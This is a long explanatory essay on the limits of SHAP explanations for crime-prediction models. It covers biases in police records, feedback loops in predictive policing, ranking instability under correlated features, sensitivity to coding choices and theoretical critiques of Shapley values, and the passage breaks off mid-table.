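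In Philadelphia, Branas, South and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 541 vacant lots to full greening, a simpler clean-up or no treatment. The greening crews removed rubbish, planted grass and a few trees, and put up low wooden fences. In neighbourhoods below the poverty line, gun violence fell by about 29% and burglary by about 22% around treated lots, relative to untreated lots, over the 38-month study.

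When a trial is impossible, researchers look for changes that nobody made in response to crime. Clock changes, for example, suddenly make the same evening hour lighter or darker across a whole city. Vital City reports that studies in the United States and Chile found more crime when there was less daylight. Across 21 studies with credible comparison groups, new or better street lighting reduced crime by 14% on average. A citywide switch to LED lights in Dallas had no detectable effect on firearm offences, though the study may have been too small to find one.

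A SHAP chart would not produce any of these estimates. They come from comparing places that got a specific change, such as adding towers to a housing development, with similar places that didn't. The London theft paper gives management advice without this kind of comparison.

### Choosing what to test

Researchers in this field, including Pear and colleagues, usually defend SHAP as a way to help decide what to test. Trials are expensive and cities have many features, so researchers need some way to choose. The density of badly damaged buildings, which ranked first for firearm violence in Cleveland, would be a reasonable candidate, especially because the Philadelphia trial found that a different treatment of neglected property reduced shootings.

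In the three invented examples, patrols would get onto the list because their SHAP value is large, and a trial would then show the correct sign. The festival would also get onto the list, and the city would waste a trial on it. The venue would be left off, which is the more serious error because nobody would notice it. An analyst can reduce this risk by also fitting a model without past crime, which would give the venue +3. But past crime also stands in for many unmeasured features of a place, so leaving it out can increase confounding, and the list from this second model needs as much caution as the first.

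A high SHAP rank is only one reason to run a trial. The city must also be able to change the feature and afford the change, and the change should have a plausible way to affect crime. Lighting met these criteria, and researchers had studied it for decades before anyone ran a trial.

SHAP is less suited to deciding where a measure would work best. For lighting, Vital City describes this as poorly understood. Brockschmidt and colleagues distinguish variables that predict a patient's risk from those that predict how the patient responds to treatment. SHAP values from an ordinary crime model concern the first kind. They can help explain why the model rates a street as dangerous, but a dangerous street may respond weakly to better lighting if most of its crime happens indoors. Researchers can instead use a trial, or strong assumptions about confounders, to model how a measure's effect varies between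 places, and then try to explain that model. Rehill and Biddle attempted this with Australian data on schooling and concluded that existing tools for explaining predictive models were poorly suited to it.

A model that predicts crime without explaining it can still help a trial. Serious crime is rare even in dangerous places, so a trial is more likely to detect an effect if it is run where the model predicts many crimes. Chalfin and colleagues also used a lasso to choose which background variables to adjust for. They then estimated the effect of the lights with a separate regression, because they considered the lasso suitable for choosing variables but not for estimating effects.

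## What do SHAP values inherit from police data?

Crime models learn from recorded crime, which leaves out offences that nobody reported and reports that the police never entered. A feature may therefore predict the records well because people report a larger share of crimes where it is present, or because officers look harder for crime there. SHAP values do not distinguish such a feature from one that predicts offending.

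### Two areas with equal burglary

Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries a year. Residents of the first report 80% of them, perhaps because most have home insurance and need a police report to claim. Residents of the second report 40%. A model trained on these reports, with the share of insured homes as its only feature, will predict 80 burglaries for the first area and 40 for the second. With both areas as background, the baseline is 60, so insurance gets a SHAP value of +20 in the first area and −20 in the second. Insurance therefore appears to increase burglary, although both areas have the same number of burglaries.

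Testing the model on later data won't expose the mistake, because those data are police records too. If reporting habits stay the same, the predictions will match next year's records.

Unequal reporting can also hide a real cause. Suppose badly lit alleys raise burglaries in an area from 100 to 200, but residents there report 40% and residents elsewhere report 80%. The police record 80 burglaries in both kinds of area, so the alleys get a SHAP value of zero. For crimes that the public reports,

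recorded crime = offences × share that people report × share of reports that the police record

and a model trained on the left-hand side can't tell which of the three terms a feature is related to.

The last term varies too. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research on Kensington, where the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. People in racially mixed communities there were less willing to report crimes.

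Reporting can also change over time. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates policies for Bolivia and counts victims and police reports separately, because a reform that builds trust can increase reports without increasing crime. If a campaign persuaded residents of the second area to report 80% of burglaries, recorded burglaries there would double, and a model with a column for the campaign could attribute 40 extra burglaries to it.

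### Reporting rates within one city

In the United States, victims reported 63% of robberies to the police in 2018 but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to survey figures cited in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). The paper also uses a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, where the share of victims who went to the police in the first half of 2014 ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

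The district of Usaquén had the highest share of residents who had been victims (18%) and the lowest reporting rate (13%). In Kennedy, 13% of residents had been victims, and 28% of them reported the crime. Per 1,000 residents, about 23 victims reported the crime in Usaquén and 36 in Kennedy, although Usaquén had more victims.

Akpinar and colleagues then simulated six years of crime at these rates. They trained a model similar to the one behind PredPol, a US patrol-prediction product, first on all the simulated crimes and then on only the reported ones. Each day the model selected the 50 one-kilometre cells with the most predicted crime. When trained on all the crimes, it selected about the right number of cells in every district. When trained on only the reported ones, it selected on average 20.4% of the correct number in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where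 the reporting rate was 15%, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to be selected.

The reporting rates were observed, but the crimes and patrol choices were simulated. The survey also recorded where victims lived, which may not be where the crimes happened. Still, a simple moving average of past crime gave similar results, so the distortion doesn't depend on one algorithm. A boosted-tree model trained on the same records would have the same problem.

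It is hard to guess where police records understate crime. Reporting rates were low both in Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and in Ciudad Bolívar, one of the poorest, where the rate was 17%. US research has linked neighbourhood poverty to less reporting, but *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites a more recent analysis that found this link only among male residents.

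Knowing the reporting rates helps only partly. When Akpinar and colleagues divided each prediction by its district's reporting rate, the number of chosen cells in each district came closer to the truth, but the model still did not reliably choose the right cells. Correcting this error would require a reporting rate for every cell.

Officials may not adjust crime reports for reporting rates even when they have both figures. In *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, a preliminary draft, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 182 Colombian police captains which of two fictitious neighbourhoods had more crime. In their example, one neighbourhood has 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75%, which implies 160 crimes, and the other has 100 reports and a rate of 50%, which implies 200. The captains were right in 77% of cases where the neighbourhood with more reports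 also had more crime, but in only 41% of cases where they had to adjust, which is worse than guessing. They saw counts rather than SHAP charts, but a chart makes the adjustment harder because it usually doesn't show reporting rates.

### Patrols that produce records

Police records also include crimes that officers find themselves, especially drug offences, which often have no victim to report them. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police drug records from Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, while estimated drug use was spread much more evenly.

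They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records to see where it would have sent patrols each day in 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The records were real, but no police force acted on these predictions.

A separate simulation added an assumed 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in those places.

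PredPol says it doesn't predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer something to compare police records with. Another objection is that the estimates of drug use place people at home, but people don't always use drugs there. Lum thinks home is a reasonable approximation, and points out that the feedback simulation doesn't depend on those estimates.

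Feedback of this kind would make the bar for past crime grow on a SHAP chart. Suppose two areas each have 50 drug offences a month, and the share of each area's offences that officers find equals that area's share of patrols. If patrols are split 60 to 40, the police record 30 offences in the first area and 20 in the second. A model that predicts a repeat of last month has a baseline of 25, and past crime has a SHAP value of +5 in the first area. If the force then sends every patrol to the first area, the records become 50 and 0, and the SHAP value rises to +25 even though offending hasn't changed.

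*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn containing a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day, someone draws a ball to decide where the only officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gets another ball of that colour. If the officer finds crime in 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, every patrol eventually goes to the second area, because each extra ball makes another visit there more likely. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on the starting balls and on luck.

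Residents' reports weaken this loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Ensign and colleagues assumed 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, so the first area should get 56.7% of patrols. If only officers' discoveries count, it eventually gets 100%. If residents' reports are accurate and count equally, the paper's formula gives it about 60%, which removes most of the error.

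Reporting is probably less accurate than assumed, though. The same model would send two-thirds of patrols to the first of the two burglary areas, even if officers were equally likely to discover a burglary in either.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If one area gets 90% of the patrols and another gets 10%, the force discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second before retraining the model. This recovered the correct split in their simulations, but it isn't designed to correct unequal reporting by residents.

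### More recent and more direct evidence

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight settings to compare PredPol's method with ordinary hotspot maps, which show where past crime was densest. PredPol's method was the most accurate on average in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in police share in five. But the patrols it assigned became more unequal between neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings.

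In the Baltimore simulation, the direction of the bias depended on the crime data. PredPol's method shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. The result from Oakland's drug records therefore may not apply to another city or crime. The simulation treats the records as a complete list of crimes and uses one reporting rate everywhere, so it can't show the effect of unequal reporting.

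There is much less field evidence of runaway feedback. Akpinar and colleagues cite an experiment in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hotspot patrols led to only four arrests, which would add very little to the records. In a Los Angeles trial, the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. Semsar and colleagues note that this trial did not examine long-term feedback. The risk is well understood, but it is uncertain how often runaway feedback occurs in practice.

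### Crimes with more complete records

A common reply is that these problems matter less for some crimes. Police learn of most homicides, and car owners usually need a police report to claim insurance for a stolen vehicle. In Colombia, people report only 29% of crimes and 7% of extortion cases, but González and colleagues say most homicides come to light. The developers of PredPol and HunchLab have argued that their products rely on victims' reports rather than arrests.

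This is a good reason to prefer a SHAP chart for vehicle theft to one for drug offences or all recorded crime. Relying on victims' reports is a weaker defence, since the Bogotá simulation used only those reports. Homicide has a different drawback, since it is rare and, as in Cleveland and Detroit, hard to predict.

Even when the outcome data is complete, the features can still reflect police activity. For example, past drug arrests used in a homicide model partly reflect where officers patrolled. A large SHAP value for those arrests may mean that police already concentrate on places with more homicides.

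### Ethnicity with a SHAP value of zero

The algorithm in the Oakland study used no data on race but still targeted Black residents at twice the rate of white residents. Past crime was a proxy for race because it carried information about who lived where. The study is a counterexample to PredPol's claim, reported by The Markup (2021), that leaving out race data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other systems.

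Suppose a city has two districts of equal size. Group X makes up 80% of the first and 20% of the second, and drug use is the same in both. Police have recorded more drug crime in the first district, so a model based on past records sends every patrol there. These patrols affect 80% of group X and 20% of everyone else. Ethnicity isn't in the model, so its interventional SHAP value is zero. A non-zero conditional SHAP value would show only a correlation.

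A non-zero value doesn't show discrimination by itself either. Suppose an analyst trains a model on burglary counts from a victim survey, with police records and ethnic make-up as features. Residents report 40% of burglaries to the police in areas where group X is the majority and 80% elsewhere. The model learns to multiply the recorded number by 2.5 in X-majority areas and by 1.25 elsewhere. It correctly predicts 100 burglaries for an X-majority area with 40 on record and for another area with 80.

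With these two areas as background, interventional SHAP assigns +37.5 to ethnic make-up and −37.5 to recorded burglary in the X-majority area. Here the positive value shows the model correcting for an undercount. In a model trained on biased arrest data, the same value could instead show the model reproducing police prejudice. Whether a police force may lawfully use ethnicity in either case is a separate question.

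### Tests that compare groups

To look for unequal treatment, an auditor has to compare what the system does to different groups or areas.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| What share of each group lives where the model sends patrols? | Oakland (real records, hypothetical patrols): about twice as high for Black as for white residents |
| Does each group's neighbourhoods' share of police match their share of crime? | Baltimore (simulation): PredPol's method had the smallest racial gap in six of eight settings |
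| How much actual crime must an area have before the model selects it? | Bogotá (simulation): 2.7 times as much in one district as in another |
| Does the racial make-up of arrests change when an algorithm chooses the patrol areas? | Los Angeles (field trial): no significant difference |

These tests can disagree. If one district has 60% of the crime and gets 60% of the patrols, the allocation passes the second test, but the district's residents still live with more policing. The second and third tests require an estimate of crime from outside the police records. If an auditor uses the police records instead, the first burglary area appears to deserve twice as many patrols as the second.

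### What SHAP can still reveal

Once an auditor has found a disparity, SHAP can help identify the inputs behind it. In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a model whose features included recent juvenile arrests and the presence of people on probation or parole. If features like these had the largest SHAP values in the cells with the most patrols, the auditor would know that the model relied heavily on past contact with the police. Police crackdowns were the leading feature in the Incheon study, which is a similar warning sign.

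Many datasets have a single column for past crime that counts both crimes officers discovered and crimes residents reported. If the records distinguish the two, an analyst can split the column, retrain the model and compare the SHAP values. Small values for officer-discovered crime would not rule out an effect of policing on the model's predictions, because the outcome it predicts may also depend on where officers looked.

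A more informative comparison is between two models with the same features, one trained on police records and one on a victim survey. In the burglary example, insurance has a SHAP value of +20 in the first model and zero in the second, which suggests that it predicts reporting. The limited size of victim surveys makes this comparison difficult. The US survey covers around 95,000 households, but its published rates are only for the whole country and for broad urban, suburban and rural categories.

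Such surveys can still show which people are missing from the records. *Predicting latent victims using Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM)* (Iruthayaraj, Homayounvala and Yates, 2026) used data from 31,183 respondents to the Crime Survey for England and Wales to predict who had suffered a serious crime without reporting it. The model's AUC was 0.79.

A city could start with its own records when choosing places for a local survey. In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) divided more than 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City among 1,058 areas, then flagged the areas whose records differed most from those of areas with similar patterns. They don't treat a flag as evidence of under-reporting, because land use, policing or a real difference in crime could also explain it.

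## Would another model or method give the same ranking?

Two careful analysts could use the same data and the same SHAP variant and still get different features at the top of their charts, even if the police had recorded every offence. A different random seed, map cell size or way of coding a column could be enough to change the ranking. The cause is often collinearity, a correlation among features so strong that one can stand in for another.

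### Weekday and weekend footfall

Suppose that weekday and weekend footfall, each measured against its own average, are equal in every cell. In one busy cell, footfall accounts for 4 thefts above the baseline and the number of bars for another 3. An analyst fits the model three times, each time on a slightly different sample of rows, and gets these interventional SHAP values:

| Fit | Weekday footfall | Weekend footfall | Bars | Ranked first |
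|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 | 3 | Weekday footfall |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 3 | Weekend footfall |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 3 | Bars |

All three models predict 7 thefts above the baseline for this cell, and their predictions match for every other cell, so no accuracy test on these data can distinguish them.

Real weekday and weekend footfall counts aren't perfectly correlated, so refits would differ a little in their predictions. They would differ most in unusual places, such as an office district that is as crowded as the busy cell on weekdays but only average at weekends. There, the first model adds 4 thefts for footfall, the second adds none and the third adds 2. A city may have too few such districts to show which model is right.

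In their London burglary study, Chen and colleagues write that XGBoost "can manage multicollinearity effectively". That is reasonable for predictions, since all three models above predict equally well, but it doesn't extend to how SHAP divides credit among correlated features. Their earlier theft study ranked weekday visits to places to stay, eat and drink above weekend visits to the same places, and only repeated fits could show whether that order would hold. In the Cleveland study of violence, the ten highest-ranked features changed when the researchers removed highly correlated features.

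Boosting can divide credit among correlated features especially unevenly. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how small sampling differences can determine which of these features is used in the early splits. The errors left for later trees then make that feature more likely to be used again. Credit therefore builds up on one feature of the group, and with a different sample it might have been another.

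### Adding up a group of features

An analyst can avoid the problem by reporting weekday and weekend footfall as one item. Their values sum to 4 in every fit, so footfall always ranks above bars. For a chart of mean absolute SHAP, the analyst should add the signed values within each cell, then average the absolute values of those sums across cells. If a fourth fit gave +6 to weekday footfall and −2 to weekend footfall, the group would still contribute 4, but adding the absolute values would give 8.

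The sum hides whether thefts follow the weekday or the weekend crowd, which a commander drawing up a rota would want to know. It also favours subjects with many columns. If a model has 20 columns for past burglary and one for street lighting, past burglary has more chances to accumulate credit. An analyst who chooses the groups after seeing the chart can also influence which one ranks first, so it's better to fix them beforehand.

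### Why no single ranking fits every refit

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states this problem as a theorem about three properties of a ranking. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first is more important in the model, for example when it has a higher mean absolute SHAP value. It is stable if it stays the same for every refit. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

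The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, some fit ranks the first higher and some other fit ranks the second higher. Under that assumption, no ranking can have all three properties. In the footfall example, a complete ranking has to place either weekday or weekend footfall higher. If weekday footfall is higher, stability requires the same order for the second fit, but faithfulness to that fit requires the reverse, because weekday footfall has 0 there and weekend footfall has 4. Placing weekend footfall higher leads to the same contradiction with the first fit.

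Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. They describe the argument as deliberately simple. The difficult part is showing that real models meet its assumption. For boosted trees, they assume that any feature in a group can be used for the first split and that this feature is then used in more splits than the others. This fits how boosting works when two features are equally informative and the training involves some randomness.

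Their estimate of how lopsided the result will be is much rougher. If two features have a correlation of ρ, the formula gives the feature chosen early 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other. At a correlation of 0.9, that ratio is about 5.3, but in their simulations it was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3. They also convert splits into SHAP values by assuming that the two are proportional, which holds only loosely in their tests.

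The theorem therefore covers boosted trees, but it doesn't mean that every chart with correlated features is unstable. If weekday footfall predicts theft clearly better than weekend footfall, nearly all refits may agree. Caraker and colleagues approximate the share of refits that reverse the usual order as

share reversed = Φ(−Δ / σ)

where Δ is the average gap in importance between the two features, σ is the standard deviation of that gap across refits, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no average gap, the order is a coin toss. With a gap of one standard deviation, about 16% of refits reverse it, and with two, about 2%.

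Instability in the ranking matters when an analyst wants to generalise from one fitted model to what predicts theft in the city. It does not matter when the analyst only wants to explain why the model now in use flagged a certain cell, because that model's SHAP values are the right ones for this purpose, whatever a refit would give.

### How often rankings change in practice

In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 inside each group, two XGBoost fits disagreed about the order of two features 48% of the time when the features came from the same group, and less than 2% of the time when they came from different groups. Results on real data varied more. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time, but another pair with a correlation of 0.82 did so only 2% of the time, because one of them was clearly more important. On Lending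 Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs, although the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86.

Caraker and colleagues also fitted 20 XGBoost models to each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of these datasets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the fits. This happened in 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the other 43. They call the overall figure of 68% a lower bound because 20 fits can miss an unstable pair. But a dataset with many pairs is also more likely to count as unstable by chance. They calculate that a pair that reverses in only 5% of fits has a 7.5% chance of crossing the 10% threshold. With 20 such pairs, if they were independent, at least one would cross it about 79% of the time.

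One of their datasets, Communities and Crime, describes violent crime in US communities with 126 features. Of the 7,875 pairs of features, 2,975 (38%) were unstable. Of their tests, this one is the closest to the models in crime studies, but the count includes pairs far down the ranking, whose order nobody would act on. Each fit also used a different test set, which adds some variation. When they held the test set fixed for the breast cancer data, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102.

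Explanations of single cases may be less stable than overall rankings. In a simulated lending example with five correlated income features, 43% of refused applicants got a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used. A police force that briefs officers on the main reason for each cell's risk could have the same problem.

On the breast cancer data, LightGBM and CatBoost, two other boosting programs, produced about as many unstable pairs as XGBoost. A neural network produced more than twice as many as XGBoost. In theory, a random forest should share credit more evenly because its trees grow independently, but Caraker and colleagues did not test this.

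Their preferred remedy is to average the importance scores from many fits. With 25 fits per average, the simulated groups disagreed less than 1% of the time, but the two tumour measures still swapped places 30% of the time. That rate fell to zero with 50 fits per average, but there were only 50 models in total, so there was no second average to compare with the first.

### Coding the same information differently

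In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how the coding of a feature affects its rank. They used census data on people in Virginia and XGBoost models that predict, for example, whether someone earns more than $50,000.

In one experiment, researchers sorted ages into bands and trained a new model on the recoded data. For some people, age moved by as much as 20 places in the importance ranking. The ranking was that long because each category of job, education and so on had its own column. With more bands, age generally became more important, since the model could use finer distinctions.

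In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to SHAP. They divided age into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median of their band. For one person, the SHAP value of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first to fifth in the ranking. Some change is to be expected, because replacing an age with a band's median slightly alters the input. The researchers required only that the explanation still implied the same yes-or-no prediction, which it did for 89% to 97% of people, depending on the number of bands. They also showed that someone who wanted to hide the role of age could search for the band boundaries that pushed it furthest down the ranking.

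Crime researchers often make such choices. For the Ghent burglary study, Khalfa and colleagues described eight kinds of places, such as shops and hotels, by both density and distance to the nearest one, and 11 other kinds by distance alone. They also merged 17 categories of land use into 10. If a kind of place has two columns, its credit may be split between them, and each may rank lower than a single column would. For example, if "licensed premises" contributes 4 thefts as a single count, separate columns for bars, pubs and clubs might get 2, 1 and 1, and all three would rank below a feature with 3.

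### The size of the map cell

Wheeler and Steenbeek predicted robberies in Dallas using cells of 200 by 200 feet, or about 60 metres a side. A 750-metre square in the Beijing study would hold about 150 of these cells.

Using larger cells can change the ranking even if the city stays the same. Suppose each bar adds one theft, 2% of small cells have a bar, and no small cell has more than one. In a linear model, the mean absolute SHAP value of bars is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.04 thefts. If neighbourhood income raises or lowers the prediction for every small cell by 0.03 thefts, bars rank first.

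If we now merge the cells into blocks of 25 that share the same income, the contributions of income within a block all have the same sign, so they add up to 25 × 0.03 = 0.75. Most of the small cells in each block have no bar, so if the bars are scattered at random, their mean absolute SHAP rises to only about 0.60 and income now ranks first.

There is more evidence on how cell size affects accuracy. *Comparing machine learning-based crime predictions across micro-geographic units* (2025) trained XGBoost models to predict three types of crime by month, on street segments and on grids of several sizes. Models using street segments identified slightly more of the crime locations than models using 50-metre cells, but both produced more false alarms than models using larger units. Cells of 200 to 500 metres gave a better balance, and hexagons did no better or worse than rectangles. The comparison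 covered accuracy, but two grids that predict equally well could still produce different SHAP rankings. Khalfa and colleagues list their own choice of 200-metre cells as a limitation, especially for conclusions about the street network.

### One burglary model, several methods

In the Ghent study, Khalfa and colleagues applied different explanation methods to the same model. They used 8,049 burglaries from 2014 to 2018 and excluded cells that were less than 5% residential, leaving 1,859 cells. Their XGBoost model used 76 features to predict whether each cell would have a burglary in a given week. They trained it on the first four years and tested it on 2018.

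The model's AUC was 0.78. The 5% of the area with the highest predicted risk contained about 21% of the cells where burglaries occurred, and the top 20% contained 58%. Most of the predictions were for the city centre, and the model rarely predicted the burglaries that occurred on the outskirts.

They ranked the features in three ways:

| Method | What it measures | Leading features |
|---|---|---|
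| Gain | How much splits on the feature reduce error in the training data | Ethnic diversity and street connectivity |
| Permutation | How far the AUC falls when the feature's 2018 values are shuffled | Transport land, residential land, street connectivity |
| Mean absolute SHAP | The average size of the feature's SHAP values | Street connectivity, transport land, residential land |

The lists overlap a good deal. Permutation and SHAP agree particularly well, and both rank ethnic diversity fourth. But each method ranks a different feature first, so a council would start by discussing ethnic diversity if it saw only the gain chart and street layout if it saw only the SHAP chart.

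Khalfa and colleagues also compared SHAP with accumulated local effects, a method that changes a feature in small steps and adds up the average changes in the prediction. Both methods showed predicted risk rising with street connectivity and then levelling off. The results matched less closely for combinations of features. In the SHAP plots, the contribution of street connectivity depended on the distance to the nearest tram stop, but accumulated local effects showed this only for a narrow range of connectivity scores.

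For individual cells, they compared SHAP with LIME. LIME creates many altered versions of the cell and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those predictions, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. Unlike SHAP values, they don't have to add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline.

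LIME and SHAP can therefore disagree even if both calculations are correct. Suppose a model predicts as many thefts as a cell had last year, up to a maximum of 10, and the average prediction is 4. For a cell that had 20 thefts, the model predicts 10, so SHAP gives past theft +6. If LIME uses altered cells with between 15 and 25 past thefts, the prediction is 10 for all of them, so LIME gives past theft zero. SHAP explains the difference between the cell's prediction and the average, while LIME describes how the prediction changes when the cell's features change slightly. LIME would give a positive number if the range were wide enough to include cells with fewer than 10 past thefts, so its result depends on the range chosen.

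Khalfa and colleagues used SHAP and LIME to explain four predictions from one week in Ghent: a correct and an incorrect alarm, and a correct and an incorrect all-clear. For both alarms, both methods showed street connectivity and ethnic diversity raising the predicted risk, but LIME gave transport land more weight than SHAP did. For the correct alarm, SHAP highlighted burglaries in the previous four weeks, while LIME highlighted only the longer-term trend. Humidity lowered the predicted risk for both alarms according to SHAP but not LIME.

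As Khalfa and colleagues point out, these differences could affect what the police do. If the explanation emphasises recent burglaries, it suggests visiting victims and their neighbours quickly, before the burglar returns, while a long-term trend suggests slower measures. Khalfa and colleagues conclude that local explanations from SHAP and LIME "often diverge", but four predictions from one fitted model are too few to establish how often. They prefer SHAP for single places, partly because they consider its output more stable, but measuring stability would require repeated fits.

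### Checks to publish with a ranking

The first check is to refit the model many times on different samples and report how the ranks vary. Suppose 100 refits of the footfall model produce the first pattern in the earlier table 40 times, the second 40 times and the third 20 times. The results for the busy cell would be:

| Feature | Ranked first | Range of ranks | Average SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
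| Weekday footfall | 40 times | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Weekend footfall | 40 times | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Bars | 20 times | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| All footfall, compared with bars | 100 times | 1 | 4 |

Bars rank first on average, although the footfall features combined rank above bars in every refit. The averages alone don't show this, so a report should also include the result for the footfall group.

Changing only the seed may not be enough to test whether a ranking is stable. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 XGBoost fits gave identical rankings. XGBoost's default settings don't sample either, so the example code in their paper, which changes only the seed, would compare 25 copies of one model. Fitting each model to a different 80% of the rows avoids this problem. For crime data, leaving out whole districts or months is a harder test, because the rows for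 one cell in neighbouring months are often nearly the same.

Caraker and colleagues also propose a significance test that uses five fits. It divides the average gap between two features by its standard error and treats their order as stable if the result is at least 1.96. This test is too lenient. If the average gap equals its standard deviation, the result is √5, or about 2.2, so the pair passes. Yet by Caraker and colleagues' own formula, about one refit in six would reverse the order. The share of refits that reverse the order is easier to understand and doesn't have this problem.

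Another common measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a feature's importance across fits divided by its mean. In the table, it is about 0.9 for weekday footfall and zero for bars. The rank of bars still changes because the importance of other features changes, so the coefficient can't replace a range of ranks. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance dependent cost sensitive credit* (2025) combined the coefficient with a measure of how well whole rankings agree, and varied how rare the predicted outcome was. Caraker and colleagues found in simulations that rankings are less stable when the outcome is rare, as it was in Ghent, where only 1.5% of the training rows had a burglary.

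The last check is to repeat the ranking on a period not used in training, as Khalfa and colleagues did with 2018, and to publish the accuracy for that period beside it. If weekday and weekend footfall rose and fell together in the training years but diverged later, for instance because more people worked from home, refits that had made similar predictions would start to make different ones, and the new data could show which predicts better.

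## Do SHAP explanations deserve trust?

A SHAP ranking can stay the same every time the model is refitted and still mislead readers. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Defenders stress that SHAP values account exactly for a prediction. Critics reply that people usually want to know something else, such as what would change the prediction, which SHAP values don't reliably show. Both sides have a point, but the objections matter little to a developer looking for faults in a model, more to a city that sorts areas by their SHAP values, and most to a police force that has to justify a decision.

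### Exact accounting and its limits

SHAP's main strength is that its values add up to the whole difference between a prediction and the baseline. They are also consistent, unlike the older scores from Saabas's method in the fever and cough example. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that if a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, interventional SHAP recovers each curve's contribution, measured from its average.

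SHAP can also expose faults, as it did when Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of two operating rooms. A crime analyst might use it to find a data leak, which is a feature with information that nobody would have when making the prediction. If a table for predicting robberies included detectives' overtime in the same month, the model would probably rely on it heavily, and its long bar would prompt someone to ask where the column came from. A long bar doesn't prove that a feature is a leak, because past crime also has one for legitimate reasons. Careful analysts look for leaks before fitting anything. For *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*, a study of home internet use, Han (2026) removed 23 survey columns that came close to stating the outcome, such as whether people had any internet subscription.

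Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept the mathematics but doubt that the properties of Shapley values ensure a good explanation. They focus on additivity, the property that lets software treat each tree separately. In the first theft example, SHAP divided 5.4 thefts into 2.2 for the venue and 3.2 for past theft. Another rule could divide the total equally among the features that ever change the prediction, giving 2.7 to each. Only additivity rules this out, because the values would still add up to the total, treat equal features equally and give nothing to features that never change the prediction.

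Kumar and colleagues argue that when features interact strongly, SHAP values can be as unhelpful as giving every feature in a linear model an equal share, which would hide the differences in their contributions. Suppose a model multiplies two independent measures of a cell, each with an average of zero. For a cell with the values 1 and 10, the prediction is 10 and the baseline is 0, so SHAP gives each feature 5. Yet raising the first measure by one would add 10 to the prediction, while raising the second by one would add only 1. Equal credit is a reasonable way to divide the prediction, since neither measure moves it without the other, but it misleads someone who wants to know which measure to change.

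They also object to the baseline. People usually explain why one thing happened rather than another, and SHAP uses the average prediction as the alternative. In the first theft example, that average was 6.6 thefts, although the model only ever predicted 2, 4, 6 or 12. An analyst can largely meet this objection by choosing a different background, such as other nightlife cells.

### An irrelevant feature at the top of the chart

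Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that exact Shapley values can rank features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones.

This definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of a case's features is sufficient for the prediction if fixing them at their actual values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

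Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a function of two yes-or-no features. Multiplying its outputs by 4 and adding 2 turns it into a small theft model:

| Shopping centre | High past theft | Predicted thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
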